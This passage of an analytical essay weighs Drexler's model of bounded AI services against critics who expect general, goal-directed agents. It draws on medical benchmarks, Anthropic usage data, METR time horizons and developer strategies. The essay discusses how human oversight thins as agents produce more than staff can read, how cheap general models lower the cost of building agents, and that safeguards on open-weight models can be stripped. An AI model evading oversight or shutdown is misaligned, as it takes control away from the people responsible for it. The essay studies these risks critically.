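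The source of the questions may also matter. In one study favouring general models, which Feng and colleagues mention, the questions came from a workplace version of ChatGPT and 12 physicians from one institution scored the answers. Doctors probably ask ChatGPT and OpenEvidence different questions, so each kind of system may do best on the questions its own users ask. Simon Spichak, who reported on the controversy for the medical publisher JMIR, pointed to the larger problem that there is little independent evidence on whether either kind of AI improves patients' health.

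### Adapting a model that is already general

Products differ in more than specialisation, such as in the sources they search and how they present answers. A cleaner comparison is between a medical model and the general model its developers started from. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, includes several such pairs, and the medical version did better on most datasets. On open-ended tasks, for example, the medical model Baichuan M3 scored 0.568 and the general model Qwen3 scored 0.516.

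A much stronger general model can still beat a weaker specialist. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models on recent medical cases, and GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of the best medical model. MedGemma, a medical model with only 27 billion parameters, scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% scored by Google's general Gemini 2.5 Flash, but both scores are too low for hospital use.

These results are consistent if a stronger base model and adaptation both help. The best choice would then be an adapted version of the best general model, and *Medmarks* predicts further gains from such adaptation. *GastroGPT*, a language model customised for digestive diseases, gives some support. Experts who didn't know which model had written each answer rated GastroGPT's answers to simulated cases 8.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.6 to 7.8 for leading general models. It did better on six of seven tasks, such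 as planning treatment and making referrals, though the study was small.

Drexler made a similar point in 2023, when he wrote that general ability makes specialisation easier. He had expected separate systems to provide separate services, but a single model can translate, summarise and write code. Developers can adapt it to do one of these better or more cheaply. On this view there are still many specialised services, but they need not have separate origins.

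### Proteins and routine work

Protein research is a stronger case for models that are specialised from the start. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, so accurately that two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It learned from protein sequences and from structures scientists had measured in laboratories. Ordinary text contains very little of this information, because nobody can usefully describe the positions of thousands of atoms in prose.

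AlphaFold learned to predict a protein's structure from its sequence through end-to-end training, as Shah would have expected, but it can't translate French or plan a business. It supports Shah's view that systems should be trained end to end, and also Drexler's view that they should be specialised.

A general model can use AlphaFold as a tool instead of replacing it, much as the language model in Biomni calls on specialised biomedical software. Each part does what it is good at, which is close to what Drexler recommended. But the coordinating model still has to be broad, and Ngo was mainly worried about that model.

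The case for using small models in routine agent work is that they cost less. Meyerson and colleagues solved the Towers of Hanoi perfectly with a small, cheap model, so a larger one could not have done better. Many steps in office work, such as copying a date from a letter or choosing a folder for an invoice, are about as easy, so a company wastes money if it pays for the most capable model at every step.

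But the small model in that experiment was general too. It could also have written a poem or answered a history question, though less well than a larger model. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can do agent work more cheaply than a large one, but not that a specialised model can beat a general one. A company could also use a small general model for everything and call on a larger one only when the small one got stuck.

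### Why breadth doesn't create a goal

Even if general models completely outperformed specialised ones, that would not show that anyone needs a general agent. After corresponding with Drexler, Shah separated two questions: whether AI systems would be modular and transparent or integrated and opaque, and whether the integrated ones would pursue long-term goals. Shah disagreed with Drexler on the first question but was unsure how far they disagreed on the second. Shah thought it reasonable to expect integrated systems to specialise in bounded tasks and not search widely for long-term plans, although training might still produce a subsystem with its own aims.

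John Maxwell, a commenter under Shah's summary, suggested imagining a collection of services, each with its own algorithm, and replacing every algorithm with a single one that can learn anything. Each service, such as a translator or a route planner, would then use a much more general method to do the same task as before.

Language models, which take their goals from prompts, are a real example of this. One response to Gwern's essay on tool AI estimated that 99.9% of a chatbot's training computation goes into predicting text. Light adaptation then turns the predictor into an assistant. On this account, most of what makes the model intelligent is unrelated to pursuing goals in the world.

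If nearly all the work goes into the predictor, as the same figure suggests, anyone who has one needs little more work to build an agent. In Barnett's example, if turning the general model into an agent costs as much as adapting it to one more task, the agent would cost $1 billion to build instead of $1 trillion. The agent would still need goals, but a builder can supply them in a standing instruction, and Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that language models can play the part of an agent when asked. He also wrote that general agents might be easier to achieve than people had thought.

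Wei Dai worried that someone would connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out. A general model can do both jobs, so the builder doesn't need to find two services that work together. A general model therefore mainly lowers the cost of building a general agent. It doesn't do much to raise the agent's value above that of services, because the services can run on the same model and improve just as quickly.

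General models also remove a step at which people might have noticed a system taking on new kinds of work. In Drexler's 2019 model, a new task called for a new service, which a development service would design, test and monitor. If a general model can learn the task from a paragraph of instructions, nobody has to develop a new service. This is convenient for the customer, but it means a system can move from bookkeeping to negotiating contracts without having to pass a test in between. Ngo had pointed out that this kind of quick learning didn't fit naturally into Drexler's model.

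When people debated Barnett's revision in 2023, one commenter thought that GPT-4 was closer to a single agent than Drexler's readers would have expected, because its copies had the same memories and much the same values. Barnett replied that the copies didn't work together towards long-term goals, and that each was a bounded service of the kind Drexler had described. Barnett was right about how people were using GPT-4. But copies given a shared goal would have fewer differences to overcome than separately developed services would.

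### Trends that would favour each side

The most useful evidence would come from repeating the comparison in *Medmarks* with each new generation of models. Researchers would take the best general model, adapt a copy of it to medicine, law, finance, biology or programming, and test both on work that neither had seen. They would have to give both the same tools and sources, so that they didn't mistake a better search engine for a better model. If the adapted copy kept its lead as the base models improved, specialisation would have lasting value, as Drexler expected. If the lead shrank towards zero, Shah's prediction would look more plausible.

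Drexler's case is also stronger if specialised models stay much cheaper to run for the same quality, and if AI makes them so easy to produce that even a small clinic can afford its own. The case for general models is stronger if their price falls so far that nobody bothers to compress them. Predicting protein structures would be an especially hard test. A general model that matched AlphaFold without calling on it or any similar model would show that breadth can help even where ordinary text is of little use.

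None of these trends would show how much anyone gains from open-ended goals. To measure that, researchers would have to keep the model fixed and vary how much of a job it takes on. They could have one general model do a company's accounts, purchasing and planning as three separate services, then have it run all three together, with people setting the goals in both cases. If combining the jobs brought little benefit, companies could use very general models and still buy bounded services. If the benefit were large and grew with each generation of models, companies would have a reason to hand over whole departments, and the person who set each department's goals would have less and less to do.

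## What buyers and developers have chosen so far

Drexler's report is nearly eight years old, which is enough time to compare his expectations and his critics' with what people have bought and built. He expected customers to want results and to keep choosing the goals themselves. Gwern and Ngo expected people to stop directing the systems as they became faster. Detailed records of how people use AI cover only the last two years, and the fullest come from Anthropic, which sells the products it is studying.

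### How much of a job people hand over

Anthropic divides uses of its Claude models into automation, where someone hands over a task with little further input, and augmentation, where the person and Claude work on it together. On Claude.ai, the company's chat service, the split has stayed close to even. Augmentation fell from 57% of use to 52% during 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). PPC Land reported that it was 53% by February 2026. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* shows a larger change in 2025, when conversations in which the user delegated a complete task rose from 27% to 39% of the total.

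Businesses delegate more, and many connect Claude directly to their own software so that nobody has to type anything. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of these business uses as automation. The share had dropped sharply by February 2026, but PPC Land attributes this to a change in how Anthropic classified the work, so it may not reflect a change in what businesses were doing.

Automated translation and invoice checks are what Drexler meant by services, so these figures fit his model well. They are stronger evidence about convenience than about goals.

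Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from one to five. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat and office products, mostly because people delegated more when doing the same tasks. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of discussion, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt. Claude Code sessions use the most capable models more often, but the gap was still 0.26 points when both ran on Sonnet, a mid-range model. Part of the gap may exist because people who like delegating choose Claude Code, but it seems that a product can lead people to give up decisions even if the model is no more intelligent.

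People stayed more involved in better-paid work. On tasks from the best-paid third of occupations, users took 1.53 times as many turns as on tasks from the worst-paid third, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn. Gwern's argument implies that this pattern should eventually reverse, because keeping a well-paid person involved costs the most, but it hadn't by the middle of 2026.

### How long agents work alone

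In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study from early 2026, Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code works before it stops or someone interrupts it. As Latent Space noted, the median was about 45 seconds and had barely changed in months. Only the longest runs grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months.

That growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that the models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them. The study, which The Greek Courier republished, also found that Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but 99.9% of Claude Code runs ended within about 42 minutes. These figures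 aren't directly comparable, because METR counts the time a person would need and Anthropic counts the time Claude takes.

New users let Claude act without approving each step about 20% of the time, and this rose to more than 50% with experience. But experienced users also interrupted Claude almost twice as often. They were watching for trouble instead of approving every step, which is closer to Drexler's picture than it appears from the approval figures alone. Anthropic has since made automatic checking the default, so these habits may have changed.

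Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in Fortune's *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person.

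Amdahl's law predicts this bottleneck. Employees responded by building tools to keep track of their agents, and managers began to look for judgement and independence in new staff more than technical knowledge. So far the company has dealt with the bottleneck by putting more human effort into directing the agents, much as Shah expected. That effort can't fully solve the problem, though, because people who would need half the week just to read the output are presumably leaving a lot of it unread.

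Other companies also seem to be rearranging human work more than removing it. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI. A company that hires fewer people will have fewer people to review the work, even if it never decides to do without human reviewers.

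### Cheap and good enough

Tomašev and colleagues argued that businesses would often choose a cheaper model that was good enough over the most advanced one. In a joint investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China found that American companies were doing this with Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run. The committees say companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and perform nearly as well as the best.

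Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid the models' developers anything. Comparisons based on revenue therefore leave out this use and overstate demand for the most capable models.

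The US companies in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. These are bounded jobs that don't need an open-ended agent. But the companies adapted general models to do them, so they saved money because general ability was cheap, not because they trained a separate model for each job.

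American developers are competing for the same customers. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, reported in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (November 2026) that Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task as Meta's larger Muse Wonder. Ember scored 36 on the firm's Intelligence Index and Wonder scored 44, so customers could save most of the cost by using Ember for work that doesn't need the higher score. The price shows what Meta thinks customers want, but not how many have bought it.

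It is harder to tell whether customers pay extra for autonomy. In Anthropic's June data, the kinds of output that left more decisions to Claude also tended to use more computing, with a correlation of 0.68. But apps and games require both more choices and more code than a translation does, so the correlation doesn't show what anyone would pay for autonomy. People will evidently pay a great deal for agents that do what they are told. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from OpenAI's figures that some AI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents, which would be $5.75 million over 250 working days.

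Cheap models also make it easier to build something more dangerous. The House committees warn that someone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Their example is the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos too dangerous for general release. As Wei Dai feared, the market for adequate services is supplying parts to builders who have no interest in services.

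### Whether buyers have had a real choice

People might keep setting the goals because they want to, or because no available system could set them well. METR's measurements help distinguish between these explanations, although they mostly cover software tasks.

Time horizons have grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate the horizons' doubling time at about 3.6 months. The trend is more robust than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons.

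Equal multiples of task length don't always represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

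Real work gives much shorter horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google, using the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. An extrapolation from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's:

26.7 hours / 133 ≈ 12 minutes

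26.7 hours / 177 ≈ 9 minutes

Naam discusses two objections: some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and Anthropic's models may be further ahead. OpenAI's figures also look better at a lower standard of reliability, since its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. An owner can use an agent like that if somebody checks its work and discards the failures, but it would be foolish to leave it alone for a month.

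Models did worst on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model to write code by checking automatically whether the code works, but they have no such check for whether a research direction was worth choosing.

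Choosing what to do next is most of what a general agent would add to services. Nobody has been able to sell buyers a system that chooses goals well, so they haven't had the chance to turn one down. Drexler can fairly point out that they are buying services in enormous quantities, but they might buy such a system when one works.

### Developers as their own customers

AI companies are further along, because they use their best systems on their own work. Claude wrote over 90% of the code that Anthropic's staff and systems contributed in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Anthropic also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

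METR spent 11 weeks studying how this had affected the pace of research. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). On those figures, the company would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. The estimated doubling is very uncertain, because different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times.

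This fits Drexler's account of AI research fairly well, since people and AI systems are improving AI together and no system has had to rewrite itself. It is less clear that people still make the important choices in the quarter of the work that Claude leads. METR couldn't publish much of the evidence that might help answer that, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic explains in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions are what one would expect from a company that thought its rivals would copy anything that worked.

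OpenAI wants to go further and is trying to build a very broad system with a lot of freedom to act, though it does not list open-ended goals among its aims. In September 2026 it announced that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the intended system would work under human supervision, and that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

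Anthropic's mission statement is vaguer, committing the company to "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", which could equally mean a collection of services or a general agent. These documents don't show what either company would do if a system that chose its own research made faster progress. OpenAI does write that it shouldn't necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement, and that the decision should depend on whether people can keep control.

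### Who pays for the ambition

The companies that sell the most AI services have become more interested in general AI, so profitable services have not replaced the pursuit of it. OpenAI set its deadline for an automated researcher while selling one of the world's most popular AI services. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever, just after METR found that the company's research was accelerating.

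This fits the contest model in which a profitable by-product pays for more research on AGI, but it isn't proof. Better general models also make better services, so a company that cared only about selling services might spend the money the same way. The filing and the share sale don't distinguish research meant to improve next year's products from research meant to produce something that would make products unnecessary.

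Safe Superintelligence is a clearer case because it had no products. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company with two colleagues in 2024 and announced that it would have "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Reuters reported in September 2024 that it had raised $1 billion. Its investors were paying only for superintelligence, so at least some of the money for superintelligence doesn't depend on revenue from services and wouldn't disappear if services became perfect. But $1 billion is small beside the $81 billion, and a company with customers can raise far more. Superintelligence also need not have open-ended goals, so even these investors may not have been paying for a general agent.

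Chinese developers also depend less on customers, but for a different reason. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the leading ones are making heavy losses and rely on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing to keep going. Airbnb uses Alibaba's free Qwen models to answer its customers, but Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the company's ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence.

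### Developers who chose limits

Microsoft has moved closer to Drexler's position than its main competitors have. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. It requires models to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules to complete it.

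This would limit a model's freedom to act without limiting its breadth. It would also reduce performance, since a model that sometimes has to fail will complete fewer tasks. Microsoft may think that customers will accept that. In October its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it. A bank that agrees has a commercial reason to prefer the limited product. But Microsoft hasn't yet used the draft in training, and a revised version isn't due to guide development until 2027, so nobody knows whether the approach can compete with models that finish more of their tasks.

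LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, has made a more radical choice. It is developing "Scientist AI", which has no goals in the world and takes no actions. One part of the system proposes theories to explain the available data, and another uses them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Scientists could use it to generate hypotheses. It could also check the actions proposed by somebody else's agent, estimate how likely each was to cause harm, and block those for which the probability was too high.

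Scientist AI resembles the tool AI that Gwern expected agents to beat. Anyone who uses it as a guard partly accepts Gwern's prediction, because a guard is useful only if other people build agents. LawZero's existence shows that some leading researchers want a non-agentic design, but LawZero depends on donations, so it isn't evidence that buyers want one.

### What governments are pursuing

In public, the Chinese government has mostly emphasized using AI throughout the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aimed for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The council has also called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a state academy described the strategy as combining cheap exports with lasting dependence on Chinese technology. A country can gain a good deal of power by supplying services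 in this way, without first building a general agent.

In the United States, people more often talk about a race. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The House committees likewise describe America as racing to build "Super Intelligence". Yet their first recommendation, which responds to evidence of what businesses were buying, is for a better service. They want American models that companies can download and adapt, because no American developer had matched the Chinese combination of price, performance and flexibility.

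Published government strategies are weak evidence about military and intelligence work, where acting without waiting for humans would help most. A government that wanted a general agent for strategic planning would have little reason to announce it. China's emphasis on applications also doesn't stop its companies from using state money to pursue other goals.

### Breadth, freedom and goals

Buyers and developers have so far chosen broad models over narrow ones. Airbnb and DoorDash adapt general models, OpenAI and Anthropic keep enlarging theirs, and even Microsoft's draft code doesn't restrict breadth. Drexler's 2019 expectation of many separately trained systems has held up poorly, though the argument about incentives doesn't depend on it.

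The evidence on how freely agents are allowed to act mostly supports the critics. People approve fewer individual steps and hand over whole tasks more often when a product makes this easy, and Anthropic's employees can't read everything their agents write. But this change has been slower than the models' abilities would have allowed. Experienced users still interrupt their agents, and the people who do the best-paid work stay closely involved.

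There is much less evidence of demand for AI that pursues open-ended goals. In Anthropic's June survey of about 9,700 Claude users, over half hoped to work with AI on something meaningful, and just over half wanted it to take over the tedious parts of their jobs. Neither hope requires an AI that decides what the job is. These users are far from typical, since about 30% work in computing or mathematics, but they are among the people most likely to try a general agent.

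Weekend use of Claude Code is slight evidence to the contrary. The uses that grow most at weekends include designing AI agents and quantitative trading, in which software decides what to buy and sell. Most of this is probably harmless tinkering. But an amateur who builds a trading agent at home resembles the person who simply wants more money, whom AI services were expected to leave unsatisfied. Anthropic's autonomy scale measures how much Claude decided while producing something, not whether the user gave it an open-ended goal, so a few hundred such agents could be running without affecting the published averages.

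Drexler's claim was also about a world in which services could do everything, and they can't yet. Where AI fails at a task, buyers have a reason to want something better, possibly a general agent. The critics predicted that people would hand over strategic decisions once AI made them well, and METR's results suggest that this condition hasn't been met either, so both predictions could still come true.

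Developers' spending is a poor guide to what a general agent would be worth, because it is based on a guess. Telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than their customers needed for years, and AI companies could be making a similar mistake about autonomy. If so, the incremental value of a general agent would have been small all along, but whatever the companies had built in the meantime would still exist.
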